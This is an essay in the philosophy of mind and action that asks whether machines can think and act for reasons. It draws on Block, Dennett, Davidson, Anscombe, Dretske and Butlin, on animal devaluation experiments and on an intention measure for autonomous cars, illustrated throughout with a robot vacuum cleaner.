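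Dennett (1994), in *Get Real*, gives little weight to what is merely logically possible. He imagines showing physicists an object whose atoms are lined up like those of a magnet but which doesn't attract iron. The object would cast doubt on their whole account of magnetism, which would worry them far more than whether to call it a magnet. Dennett claims that, in our world, only an intelligent, thinking agent will ever pass the Turing test.

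Dennett also urged Block to consider defining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly *without* an exponential explosion in the work required. This definition excludes the tree. Block replies that adopting it also concedes his point, because it puts a condition on how the machine produces its answers. He seems right, since anyone who adds the condition accepts that even a complete description of behaviour leaves out something that bears on intelligence.

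Dennett's claim about our world can be true as well, because it is about evidence. A computer with a gigabyte of memory has no room for 10³⁰ separate replies. If it could respond sensibly in every one of those ten-turn conversations, it would have to work out many of its replies. That conclusion depends on the size of the machine's memory, which is a fact about its inside, just as an engineer's tests could identify machine A only with a limit on its number of states.

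For a robot vacuum cleaner, the objection from size fails. The cleaner with a map of ten rooms and twelve doors could face 409,600 situations. Four bits are enough to record which door to take next, so a complete list of answers would occupy about 200 kilobytes. The manufacturer could run the route search for every situation before the cleaner leaves the factory and install only the results. This cleaner would look up its route, but it would have the same policy as one that searches for it. Under Dennett's definition of an intentional system, we can say the same things about both cleaners.

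### Whose intelligence is it?

Block says that all the intelligence the talking machine shows belongs to its programmers. If it makes a good pun, one of them thought of that pun. He compares it to a two-way radio, which also gives sensible answers when a sensible person is at the other end. Unlike the person on the radio, the programmers never hear the judge's questions, so they had to answer all of them in advance.

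Block doesn't think the same is true of every machine that people have programmed. If engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, it might produce answers that none of them had thought of. The machine's intelligence would be its own, just as a child's is, however much the parents did to produce it.

Dennett objects that preparing answers in advance can be a sign of intelligence. A navigator who looks up a position in a book of tables isn't being mindless, because the tables hold the results of hard calculations somebody did ashore. If we learned that Oscar Wilde had lain awake composing replies to remarks people might make, we might be disappointed, but the witticisms would still be his. Dennett thinks it makes little difference when the work is done, so long as the answer arrives in time.

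This works for Wilde because he both composed and delivered the lines. If he had written them for an actor, we would still credit Wilde. Dennett grants that inspecting a machine with a giant table might leave us unsure who the intelligent agent was. So the prepared answers are good evidence that *somebody* thought about the questions, but they don't show that the machine did, which is what we need to know before we attribute reasons to it.

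Block's argument doesn't depend on the machine having programmers. In a footnote, he supposes that the same machine came into existence by cosmic accident, with no makers whose intelligence it could reflect. He says it would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as elementary. He admits that he can't say much about what richer processing would require, but he says it need not resemble ours. He thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that Martians were intelligent if they behaved as we do but their minds worked very differently.

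The article *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues, against Block, that the machine is unintelligent because of its verbal behaviour, not its processing. That behaviour has obvious gaps, since a tree written last year has no sensible reply to a question about this morning's news, and every tree comes to an end. Block's answers were that a castaway who has heard no news for 25 years can still think, and that people also stop talking eventually.

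### What a stored tree lacks

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson try to say what is missing. They extend Block's example to a robot, nicknamed Blockhead, that contains a tree for the entire life of a man called Jones. The tree covers everything that might affect the surface of Jones's body over 150 years and the movement he would make in each case, so Blockhead does whatever Jones would do.

Jones's thoughts on Monday help produce his thoughts on Tuesday. If he learns on Monday that a bridge is closed, he may draw conclusions from that for weeks. Blockhead's responses for Tuesday were already in the tree on Monday. Monday's events determine which part of the tree it uses next, but not what that part contains. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson compare this to a recipe for roast duck that sends the cook to another page for the sauce but has no effect on what is on that page. They conclude that Blockhead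 has no thoughts, because beliefs have to develop out of earlier beliefs and experiences.

If they are right, the cleaner that looks up its routes is a better candidate for having beliefs than Blockhead is. To find the correct entry, it must keep a record of where the dock is and which doors are open. When its sensors detect that somebody has shut the kitchen door, that record changes and affects every route the cleaner takes until the door opens again. But the cleaner does not work out the route from the record, because a computer did that in the factory. If we swapped the searching cleaner for this one, we might therefore still say "it believes the kitchen door is shut", but we could not say "it worked out that going through the study would be quicker".

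### A body controlled from Mars

In 1983 the philosopher Christopher Peacocke imagined a body that looks human but sends the signals from its sense organs to a computer on Mars. The computer stores a vast but finite list of how a typical human with a given past would respond to given stimulation. It looks up the right response and sends it back by radio, and the body moves as a person's would. Peacocke thought it obvious that this body had no beliefs or desires.

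The list matters more here than the radio. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson argue that a functionalist, who defines mental states by what they do, should hardly care if someone moves an android's computer brain outside its body and connects it by radio. If the system could think before, it still can, though part of the thinker is now elsewhere. Likewise, if a robot cleaner sent its map to the manufacturer's computer and got its routes back, we could still ask whether the cleaner and the computer together have beliefs about the doors.

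Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson also mention Jane, whose apparently normal behaviour is produced by distant puppeteers. The puppeteers have minds, as did the neighbour who secretly steered the cleaner. But if Block is right about stored lists, there is no mind at either end of Peacocke's radio link.

### Could one state in the diagram be a belief?

These arguments exclude some mechanisms but don't establish which would be good enough. In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam made a proposal in terms that engineers already used. The simplest version, as Block summarises it in *Troubles with Functionalism*, identifies mental states with the total states of a machine. A machine table defines these states by their connections to one another and to inputs and outputs, and it describes the inputs and outputs without using mental terms.

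*What Psychological States are Not* (Block and Fodor, 1972) criticises the theory that anything with a mind has a single best description as a machine table, and that each type of mental state it can be in is one of the states in that table. Some transitions between states may be a matter of chance. On this theory, a machine's desire to recharge could be one of the states in its table.

One attraction of the theory is that it doesn't restrict minds to creatures with brains like ours, since a system made of neurons and one made of silicon could have the same machine table. Another is that, unlike behaviourist theories, it doesn't require each attitude to have its own characteristic behaviour, because a machine table defines states partly by how they lead to other states.

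However, a machine described by a machine table can be in only one state at a time. The cleaner with the map may need to have several beliefs at once, such as that the dock is in the bedroom, that the kitchen door is open and that the study door is shut. Each of its 409,600 states specifies all of these together. No single state can be the belief that the kitchen door is open, because the map shows that door as open in 204,800 of them. Block and Fodor suggest that a better model is a set of machines that run side by side and exchange signals.

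Beliefs also have parts. The belief that the dock is in the bedroom and the kitchen door is shut contains the belief that the kitchen door is shut. A list of states can't represent this, because state 204 isn't a part of state 205. A finite list also can't include every belief a person is capable of. Someone who knows that 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4 can continue to 3 + 3 = 6 and beyond, limited only by memory and lifespan. Block and Fodor compare beliefs to sentences, which people build from a limited vocabulary by applying rules repeatedly.

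The theory also makes it too hard for two machines to share a state. Two states count as the same only if they have the same outputs and lead to the same next states. Imagine two of the three-state cleaners, identical except that one plays a tune while it charges. Their Charging states differ. Their Seeking states must then differ too, because they lead to different Charging states, and so must their Cleaning states. The cleaners have no states in common, so according to the theory they can't share a single desire. In Block and Fodor's example, two people stub their toes, and one is most likely to say "damn" and the other "darn". The theory implies that they have different kinds of pain.

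Block and Fodor left open the possibility that minds are machines. They distinguish the states listed in a machine table from *computational states*, which include anything we can define in terms of inputs, outputs and listed states, such as "has just typed the third symbol". We could likewise define "represents the kitchen door as open" as being in any one of those 204,800 states. A belief could still be a state of this broader kind despite their objections, but they note that this is a much weaker claim than the original theory made. Some programs avoid part of the problem by storing each intention as a separate item.

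### Does a doorstep run the cleaner's program?

All these proposals assume there is a fact about which state machine a thing is running. Putnam himself raised doubts about this. Block and Fodor report his remark that, if we count nothing as a change of state, everything realises a "null" machine, which has one state and stays in it. In 1988 he published a stronger argument, that every ordinary physical object realises every finite state machine that has no inputs or outputs.

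A stone doorstep warming in the morning sun is in a different exact physical state each minute. If, over four minutes, the cleaner goes from Cleaning to Seeking to Charging and back to Cleaning, we can call the doorstep's states in the first and fourth minutes "Cleaning", those in the second "Seeking" and those in the third "Charging". Under these names, the doorstep has gone through the cleaner's states in the right order, and each has physically caused the next.

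If Putnam's argument works, even a doorstep runs programs, so we learn nothing distinctive about a robot from its state diagram, even if the diagram is correct. The same goes for people. Searle (2002) uses the name "Cognitivism" for the view that the brain is a digital computer. If Putnam is right, the brain is a computer only in a sense that also applies to a doorstep.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a state machine's rules also cover situations that don't arise. With three states and three possible inputs, the cleaner has nine rules, but a single trip to the dock and back to work uses only three of them. Under one of the other rules, the cleaner carries on cleaning if the "contact" signal arrives during Cleaning. For the doorstep to run this program, some event would have to count as its "contact" signal, and the doorstep would have to respond correctly whenever that event occurred.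 Our labels describe only what the doorstep happened to do. If a cloud had covered the sun, the doorstep would have entered physical states that we hadn't labelled.

Chalmers recognised that this condition doesn't remove the problem completely, and Block's tree helps to explain why. Suppose an engineer builds a tree that reproduces the behaviour of the cleaner with the map and has a place for every possible history of sensor readings up to some length. We can label each place with the state the original cleaner would be in after the same history. Whatever reading comes next, the tree machine moves to a place with the correct label and produces the correct output. For as long as the tree lasts, it therefore follows every rule in the original's state diagram, including the rules that no actual run uses, even though it contains no map.

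Chalmers's solution is to describe a machine's state as a combination of parts. Each part must correspond to a separate part of the physical object, and the rules must specify how the parts affect one another. The cleaner with the map would need fourteen parts, one for the robot's room, one for the dock's room and twelve for the doors. The tree machine doesn't meet this requirement, because only its place in the tree changes.

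A diagram with fourteen parts also avoids two of Block and Fodor's objections. The robot can represent many things at once, and the part for the kitchen door can combine with any setting of the others. But the cleaner that looks up its routes in a 200-kilobyte list has the same fourteen parts as the cleaner that searches for them. An engineer would have to add the steps of the search to the diagram to show how the two differ.

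## How does the reason an agent acts on differ from a reason that merely fits?

Adding the search steps to a robot cleaner's diagram would show how the robot finds its dock, but not why it goes there. Suppose the robot heads for the dock when its battery is low and there is dirt beside the dock. The low battery and the dirt are both sensible reasons for the trip, but the robot may have acted on only one of them, or on neither.

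### Having a reason and acting on it

The same problem arises for people. Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), uses it as the main argument that reasons are causes. In the paper, a *primary reason* consists of a "pro attitude" towards actions of some kind, such as wanting them, valuing them or feeling obliged to do them, and a belief that the action in question is of that kind. If you flip a switch to light the room, your primary reason is your desire for light and your belief that flipping the switch will provide it.

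A primary reason explains an action only under some descriptions. In Davidson's example, he flips a light switch and unknowingly alerts a prowler. Both descriptions fit the same action, but his wish for light explains why he flipped the switch, not why he alerted the prowler. Similarly, the robot cleaner may wake the cat when it sets off for the dock. "Wakes cat" and "heads for dock" are both accurate labels for that event, and whoever draws the scenario diagram has to choose one before anyone asks for the robot's reason.

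Someone can have a primary reason for an action and perform the action, but not for that reason. Davidson imagines poisoning Charles, whom he wants to save from pain and also wants out of the way. Both motives fit the poisoning, and he could be wrong about which one made him do it. Davidson holds that the reason an agent acts on is the one that causes the action.

Philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein argued that a reason explains an action by placing it in a familiar pattern, without causing it. One of their examples was a driver who raises an arm when approaching a turn. The driver knows that he ought to signal and that raising an arm is how to do it, so we understand the movement as signalling. Davidson replies that all of this could be true of a driver who raised his arm for some other reason, such as to wave to a friend. The reason to signal fits the pattern whether or not it influenced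 him.

Davidson argues partly by elimination, recommending the causal view as the only one that promises to explain the "because" in "he did it because he wanted to signal". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, the point is that we have many reasons for what we do, but only one is the reason we did it. "Only one" is too strict, because people can act on two reasons at once, and perhaps a robot could too.

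### Battery or dirt?

To find out which consideration the cleaner acts on, we need to know what it would do if either one were missing. The four robots below behave alike when both are present.

| Battery | Dirt by the dock | Robot that responds to the battery | Robot that responds to dirt | Robot that needs either | Robot that needs both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | Goes | Goes | Goes | Goes |
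| Low | No | Goes | Stays | Goes | Stays |
| Full | Yes | Stays | Goes | Goes | Stays |
| Full | No | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays |

A scenario diagram of one evening with a low battery and a dirty floor covers only the top row, where all four robots go to the kitchen. No amount of detail about that evening would tell the robots apart, because they differ only in what they do on other evenings. The two middle rows are enough to distinguish all four.

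For the robot that needs either a low battery or a dirty floor, even the whole table doesn't show which one sent it to the kitchen when both were present. Suppose its program checks the battery first and reads the dirt sensor only if the charge is fine. When both are present, it never reads the dirt sensor, so the low battery sent it to the kitchen. Another robot could check for dirt first and have the same column in the table. The difference between a reason that operated and one that merely fitted can therefore depend on the program as well as the policy.

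Having a cause isn't enough to make something a reason, since what a mousetrap does also has causes. On Davidson's account, the cause must also be an attitude, such as a want. The rules in a state table never mention wants, but this doesn't show that a want can't cause what the cleaner does. In reply to a similar argument, Davidson points out that one event can cause another even if no law connects them under the descriptions we use. If page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* reports a hurricane and page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune* reports the catastrophe it caused, nobody looks for a law about page numbers. Likewise, "It turned because it wanted to recharge" could be true of a robot whose rules mention only voltages, provided that some state of the robot really is a want.

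### Anscombe's question

In *Intention* (1957), one of the works Davidson was arguing against, Elizabeth Anscombe starts from a question rather than a cause. She holds that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense in which the answer would give a reason for acting. The question doesn't apply if the person can truthfully say, "I wasn't aware I was doing that." It does apply if the answer is "for no particular reason", just as we can ask how much money is in someone's pocket when the answer is "none". If someone knocks a cup off the table because a face at the window made them jump, the face is a cause of what they did but not a reason for acting.

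The answers to "Why?" often form a series. In Anscombe's best-known example, a man is moving his arm up and down to work a pump, working the pump to fill a house's water tank, and filling the tank to poison the people in the house. Each answer is a wider description of what he is already doing. We could likewise say that the robot cleaner is turning its wheels to get to the kitchen, and going to the kitchen to reach the dock. A scenario diagram shows these events in order, but their order doesn't mean that the robot does one for the sake of the other.

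A machine could act for a reason even if it can't answer "Why?" Anscombe attributed intentions to animals because we naturally describe what a cat is doing *in* crouching and creeping forward with its eyes on a bird. But describing the cleaner this way isn't enough to show that it has reasons, since we also say that a heart beats in order to move blood round the body, and nobody thinks the heart has a reason of its own for beating.

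Anscombe can also appeal to the fact that people usually know what they are doing, and why, without watching themselves. The silent cleaner shows no sign of such knowledge. "To recharge" and "to clean up the dirt" would both be suitable answers to the question, so we still need a way to choose between them. Adding a loudspeaker wouldn't settle the choice by itself, because an engineer could record either answer for it to play.

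### The right cause by the wrong route

The causal view has a problem of its own, which Davidson described a decade after his original paper. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief cause the movement they gave him a reason to make, but he doesn't let go intentionally.

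Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*. The chain can also go wrong after the movement. In an example from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at somebody and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. David Armstrong proposed that the result must come about in roughly the way the agent had reasoned it would. This condition excludes the pig case, since the gunman expected the bullet to kill the victim. But the climber's chain goes wrong between the thought and the movement, and Davidson despaired of saying how attitudes must cause a movement for it to count as intentional. By 1978 he called his account of acting with an intention "incomplete and unsatisfactory", because it still required attitudes to cause an action "in the right way".

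A cleaning robot could have the same problem. Suppose that setting the goal "reach the dock" crashes its faulty processor. The robot restarts without the goal and, as it does after every restart, turns left and drives straight ahead. The dock happens to be in that direction. The goal caused the trip, and the trip was the one the goal required, but the robot wasn't pursuing the goal during the trip.

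If somebody moved the dock to the bedroom, this cleaner would still go left, whereas a working one would go to the bedroom. So we might require the direction a cleaner moves to depend on what it represents about the dock. That would exclude the crash, but not the neighbour who secretly steers the cleaner. If the neighbour can see the cleaner's goal and map on a screen, and always drives it where the goal and map indicate, its movements depend on both in every detail, but only because of what the neighbour decides.

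Engineers have an advantage over philosophers of human action because a robot's design specifies which parts should carry the signal from its goal to its wheels. If the goal moves the wheels by way of a crash or a neighbour instead, the robot isn't working properly. But we can't conclude that a robot working properly is acting for a reason, because a thermostat also has a specification.

### What would have happened otherwise

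List takes a different approach, which he developed with the philosopher Peter Menzies. He requires an agent's mental states to be *difference-making causes* of its actions, which means that two counterfactuals must be true:

1. Without the mental state, the agent would not perform the action.
2. With the mental state, in other similar circumstances, it would perform the action.

In his example, the intention to vote "yes" makes him raise his arm at a committee meeting. If he hadn't intended to vote "yes", he wouldn't have raised his arm, and if he had the same intention at a similar meeting, he would raise it again.

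The conditions explain how a goal can cause a movement even though electrical processes underlie it. List argues that exact physical states are usually too fine-grained to be difference-makers. Suppose the cleaner's memory has one bit for the goal of docking and ten for a clock. It can hold 2,048 patterns, and the goal is set in 1,024 of them. If the memory had held a different pattern, the only change might have been the time on the clock, and the cleaner would still have gone to the dock, so the exact pattern fails the first condition. The goal meets both conditions if the cleaner goes to the dock when, and only when, the goal is set.

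Machine B, the cleaner that docks after three rooms, would have docked even with a full battery, so its battery state fails the first condition. This is the right result, but the conditions don't always agree with our judgement about which reason operated. The robot that checks its battery first and its dirt sensor second is an exception. When its battery is low and the floor is dirty, the low battery sends it to the kitchen, but it would have gone there for the dirt anyway, so the low battery also fails the first condition.

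Davidson discusses a related case where an outside force would have made someone do the same thing if he hadn't chosen to. He says the choice still determines whether the person does it *intentionally*. This answer would help if the owner had been about to carry the cleaner to the dock. It doesn't help with the dirt, because the trip would be equally intentional, or equally unintentional, whichever sensor prompted it.

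The crashing cleaner is the opposite kind of exception. Its goal satisfies both conditions, as long as the dock is in the kitchen in all "similar circumstances", even though the goal causes the trip by a deviant route.

The conditions also assume that we have already identified a mental state. The three-state cleaner's seeking state determines whether its wheels turn, but that doesn't make it a desire. List therefore asks separately whether the system is an agent, and advises against treating a thermostat or a simple chess computer as one that makes free choices. We can describe the chess computer with a rule that takes it from each position to the next, without mentioning choice. He adds a qualification, useful for robots, that if we can state the rule only by referring to the scores the computer is maximising, we may not have removed choice from the description.

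### Dretske's stronger demand

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske argues that an agent acts for a reason only if the meaning of an inner state helps to explain why that state controls the agent's movement. A belief can cause a movement without meeting this condition, just as a soprano's singing can shatter a glass whatever the words mean.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out what this requires:

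- An inner state of the system is correlated with some feature of its surroundings.
- The system learns to produce a certain output when it is in that state.
- It learns this partly because of the correlation.

In Butlin's example, a bird learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at some and finds them palatable, and a connection forms between that state and pecking. The connection formed because the state correlated with red pellets, so the state's meaning is part of the reason the bird now pecks.

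Dretske separates the event that triggers a movement from the cause that set the system up to respond in that way. Pressing a doorbell triggers the ring, but the electrician's wiring explains why pressing it has that effect. In a hand-programmed cleaner, a low battery reading triggers the trip to the dock because an engineer connected the two. She did so because she knew what the reading indicates. The reading's meaning therefore helps explain the trip, but it does so through her beliefs and wishes, so the reason is hers.

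A cleaner that learned where the dock is would be different. Suppose it uses Q-learning, a method in which a robot estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. After each action, the robot adjusts its estimate for that action towards the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best action now open to it. Say charging brings a reward of 10, the discount is 0.9 and each adjustment covers half the gap between the estimate and that total. The robot starts in the hall, turns left into the kitchen and drives onto the dock.

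| | Value of turning left in the hall | Value of driving onto the dock from the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 |
| After one trip | 0 | 5 |
| After two trips | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| After three trips | 4.5 | 8.75 |

Turning left brings no immediate reward. It gains value on the second trip because by then the robot has a positive estimate for what it can do in the kitchen. If the dock had been in the bedroom all along, turning right would have gained value instead. The robot's inner states came to control its wheels as they do because of what those states correlated with in this house.

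Once both cleaners are working, their goals of docking can satisfy List's two counterfactuals equally well, but only the cleaner that learned meets Dretske's condition. It still qualifies even though an engineer chose charging as its reward, because the bird didn't choose to like pellets either.

However, we can't always tell from how an agent learned which reason it acts on. If there was dirt beside the charging dock on every training run, the view that now attracts the robot cleaner was correlated with both. Either correlation could explain why the view attracts it, so we can't tell from the history alone whether the robot learned to look for power or for dirt.

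### Is learning necessary, and is it enough?

According to Butlin, Dennett objected that Dretske gives no good reason to require learning when evolution or design could produce the same arrangement. One answer is that without this requirement, thermostats would count as agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin finds this answer simple but unsatisfying. It shows only that some designed systems lack reasons, not that all of them must. A better answer may be that a learner has some independence from what its designers knew.

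Requiring a history has counterintuitive consequences. Butlin accepts that if a perfect replica of a living adult emerged by chance from a swamp, it would not at first be an agent, though it would behave like one. In a more practical case, a manufacturer could train one cleaner and copy its learned values into ten thousand others. The first cleaner's learning would explain why each copy turns left, but the copies did not do that learning themselves. Dretske's conditions require the system itself to learn, so they seem to exclude the copies. But it would be odd if only the first cleaner had a reason to go to the kitchen.

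Butlin mainly objects that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a program from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories, learned to answer "panda" because some of its inner states were correlated with pictures of pandas. It satisfies all three conditions, yet it doesn't seem to pursue anything. Butlin therefore also requires the learning to be sensitive to how an output helps the system do well later by changing what it faces next. AlexNet's answers had no effect on which picture came next, whereas the cleaner's left turn gained value because it led to the kitchen.

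Another system could learn to copy the trained cleaner's movements from a list of correct answers. It would have the same policy, but on Butlin's view it would not be an agent, because its learning did not depend on where each movement led. If Dretske or Butlin is right, even a complete and accurate diagram of the running program is not enough to show that a robot acts for a reason. We would also need a record of how the program came to be that way.

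### Can a machine act for the right reasons?

Some philosophers think that no such record would help. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) discuss weapons that would choose and attack targets without a human decision. They argue that moral judgement can't be reduced to rules for a machine to follow. Their second objection would apply even if a weapon always chose correctly. We would be troubled by a soldier who attacked only legitimate targets but did it out of racial hatred. We would also be troubled by a sociopath who kept to the laws of war but was unmoved by moral considerations, and they argue that an autonomous weapon would be like the sociopath.

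Purves and colleagues argue that acting for a reason takes either a belief and a desire or an attitude of treating some consideration as a reason, and that artificial systems can have neither. They see this as an objection to autonomous weapons, but allow that other considerations could outweigh it, for instance if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

The weakest part of this argument is the claim that machines can't have the attitudes. Dennett and List would both say that it depends on the machine. Ned Block, whose work Purves and colleagues cite against the idea of an artificial mind, did not rule out intelligent machines. Their treatment of landmines also contains some tension. They say that an "autonomous" landmine would be open to their objection and an ordinary one would not, because only the autonomous one would choose whom to kill. This implies that a machine can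 be enough of an agent to choose without being able to choose for a reason.

A more constructive reply is to build machines whose actions depend partly on moral considerations. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) proposes a filter for a robot that learns from rewards. The filter contains rules that link morally relevant facts to the kinds of action they favour, and priorities for when the rules conflict. Before the robot chooses an action, the filter removes any that the rules and priorities exclude. A cleaning robot might have one rule that a child asleep in the hall favours waiting and another that a water leak favours going through, with the leak taking priority. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes machines of this kind as recognising reasons, inferring obligations from them and being bound by the result.

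If the cleaner waits because of this filter, the sleeping child is more than a consideration that happens to fit. The cleaner would have gone ahead if the child hadn't been there, and it would wait again if a child were asleep there on another evening. If engineers wrote the rules by hand, Dretske would still say the reason was the engineers'. *Acting for the Right Reasons* partly anticipates this by aiming for a robot that learns its rules from a moral judge's feedback. Even so, the robot could learn to wait for sleeping children only because waiting pleases the judge. *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (2023) suggests checking whether a machine goes on helping when helping requires a greater sacrifice. Its tests left the question open, since the agents might have been just as indifferent to sacrifice when nothing moral was at stake.

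## Which tests of behaviour give evidence of intention?

Psychologists who study animals also have to distinguish between motives that would produce the same behaviour, and they can't ask the animals. They use counterfactual tests to find out what an animal would do if one feature of its situation or inner state were different. They need many of these tests because too many explanations fit a single act. In *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, Jonathan Bennett (1990) calls one-off cases uninterpretable and recommends studying how an animal responds to whole classes of sensory input.

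### When the reward loses its value

In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, the psychologists Heyes and Dickinson (1995) defend a standard they proposed in 1990. Before we say that an animal acts intentionally, we need experimental evidence that it acts from a desire for some outcome and a belief that the act will bring that outcome about. An animal with this desire and belief should stop if it no longer values the outcome or if the outcome no longer depends on the act.

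The usual way to test for the desire is outcome devaluation. *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations* describes a version in which rats have learned one action that brings grain pellets and another that brings sucrose pellets.

1. The experimenters let a rat eat as much as it likes of one of the foods for an hour.
2. They put it where it can perform both actions for ten minutes, but neither action brings any food.
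3. They offer it both foods freely, to check that it really has gone off the one it ate earlier.

A rat that acts for the sake of the food should now favour the action that used to bring the other kind. A rat that was merely full or tired would do less of both actions. The experimenters withhold the food in the second step so that the rat has to rely on what it already knows about which action brings which food. Otherwise it could learn by trial and error that one action now brings something it doesn't want.

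In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice with limited training passed a test of this kind. They pressed a lever less often after 45 minutes of drinking the flavour it had delivered than after drinking a different flavour.

Experimenters can also make the food repellent. In *Inhibition of vascular adhesion protein 1 protects dopamine neurons*, rats drank sucrose solution in plastic tubs, away from the lever, and half of them then received injections of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1* reports a similar procedure with rats that had earlier received amphetamine. They visited the food tray less often than rats whose food was still attractive, so they clearly found the food less appealing, but they pressed the lever just as much. Psychologists call this kind of pressing a habit. The test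 therefore classifies actions rather than animals, because the same rat, in the same ten minutes, did one thing that depended on the value of the food and another that did not.

### Devaluing the dock

To run this test on a robot cleaner, we have to make the dock useless while leaving the "low" battery signal on. If we just gave the cleaner a full battery, Machine A would stay away from the dock, but only because the signal that triggers the trip had gone.

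The cleaner that learned its route by Q-learning shows how this might work. After three trips, it estimated the value of turning left in the hall at 4.5 and of driving onto the dock from the kitchen at 8.75. Suppose the owner unplugs the dock, carries the robot to the kitchen and lets it drive onto the dock three more times. Each visit brings no reward and halves the estimate for docking, which falls to about 1.1. The estimate for turning left stays at 4.5, because the robot hasn't turned left since the dock stopped working. Back in the hall with a low battery, it turns left as before. A cleaner that planned its route on a map, and had marked the dock as not working, would not turn left.

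So the Q-learning robot turns left out of habit. Yet it met both Dretske's and Butlin's conditions for acting for a reason, because it had learned to turn left from the results of doing so. Those conditions concern how a robot came to act as it does, whereas devaluation tests whether it would still act that way once the outcome had lost its value. Devaluation seems the better guide to whether the robot turned left *in order to* recharge, since this robot would turn left even if it had just found the dock dead three times.

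The test has to be short. One wasted trip from the hall lowers the robot's estimate for turning left to about 2.7, and further trips would lower it until the robot stopped turning left. An observer who watched for a week might conclude that the robot had cared about the result all along.

### When the act no longer works

Experimenters can test whether an animal believes that its act brings about an outcome by arranging for the act to prevent that outcome. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal predicted food, and that pecked at the signal whenever it appeared. The experimenters then withheld the food on every trial in which the pigeon pecked. The pecking died away because the signal no longer predicted food. Once the pigeon stopped pecking, food followed the signal again, and the pecking came back. The pigeon went through this cycle twice in forty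 trials.

Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff suggested that an animal in this position might get food often enough to go on believing that approaching it works. In one experiment with chicks and a food bowl, the chicks got food about 30% of the time. Heyes and Dickinson reply that the pigeon's cycle rules this out, because the pigeon got food only on trials when it held back, and getting food started it pecking again. If it had believed that pecking brought food, it would have had no reason to start again then.

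A robot could make the same mistake. Suppose a cleaning robot learns to drive towards a blinking light because charging has always followed the light. An engineer then installs a wireless charger that blinks before it switches on, but cuts out if the robot moves towards it. If the robot keeps alternating between staying still and driving towards the light, it is responding to the light as a sign of power, not driving there because it believes that doing so brings power.

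Heyes and Dickinson also warn against concluding too quickly that an action is *not* intentional. Making hungry rats thirsty changes how hard they work for sucrose solution only if they have previously tasted the solution and the food pellets while thirsty. Without that experience, the rats apparently don't know what the solution is worth to them when they are thirsty. Similarly, the cleaner with the map would fail the devaluation test if it had no chance to discover that the dock was dead.

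Failing the test also doesn't show what produced the behaviour. Butterfill points out in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* that "response behaviour", which is usually contrasted with purposive action, includes reflexes, learned responses and some actions that animals perform to get things. It isn't obvious that these have anything in common.

### Measuring how hard a car tries to crash

Animal experiments usually give a yes-or-no result, but *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) proposes a scale. The scale is meant to help investigators decide whether an autonomous machine that has done harm acted as if it were trying to.

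They represent the machine and its surroundings as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a function that gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state after each action. A policy here chooses an action from the current state alone. The investigator picks an event, such as a collision, and computes three probabilities for a given state:

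- *P*min, the chance of the event if the machine does its best to avoid it.
- *P*max, the chance if it does its best to bring the event about.
- *P*policy, the chance if it follows its actual policy.

Two measures follow from these:

Intention quotient = (*P*policy − *P*min) / (*P*max − *P*min)

Scope of agency = *P*max − *P*min

Suppose a car could reduce the chance of a collision to 0.2 or raise it to 0.9, and its actual policy makes the chance 0.8. The scope of agency is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so the car's choices greatly affect the chance of a collision. Its intention quotient is (0.8 − 0.2)/0.7, or about 0.86, so it is acting much as it would if it were trying to crash.

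To judge a whole run, Cano Córdoba and colleagues average the quotients, weighting each by its state's scope. If a moment later the chance of a collision is between 0.85 and 0.95 whatever the car does, and the car brakes as hard as it can, the quotient for that moment is 0 and the scope is 0.1. The average for the two moments is (0.7 × 0.86 + 0.1 × 0) / 0.8 = 0.75, whereas an unweighted average would be 0.43. Braking therefore counts little in the car's favour when it can hardly change the chance of a collision.

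The simulated accident takes place on a 60-metre stretch of road with a pedestrian crossing. A parked truck hides the pedestrian from the car, and part of the road is slippery. The car can accelerate, brake or coast, and its top speed is 5 metres per second. The model has about 120,000 states. To keep the comparison fair, Cano Córdoba and colleagues exclude policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres. They count a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intention and one of at most 0.25 as evidence against it, but only if the average scope is at least 0.5.

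In the original run, where the car hit the pedestrian, the quotient was 0.73 but the scope was only 0.18. A car designed to avoid him would have been nearly as likely to hit him on the same road with the same view. The method therefore adds variations in batches of five, changing where the road is slippery and how slippery it is, how careful the pedestrian is, and whether the truck is there.

| Car | Runs examined | Intention quotient | Scope of agency | Result |
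|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.18 | Too little scope to judge |
| Car 1 | 6 | 0.78 | 0.33 | Too little scope to judge |
| Car 1 | 21 | 0.84 | 0.50 | Evidence of intention |
| Car 2 | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Undecided |
| Car 3 | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intention |

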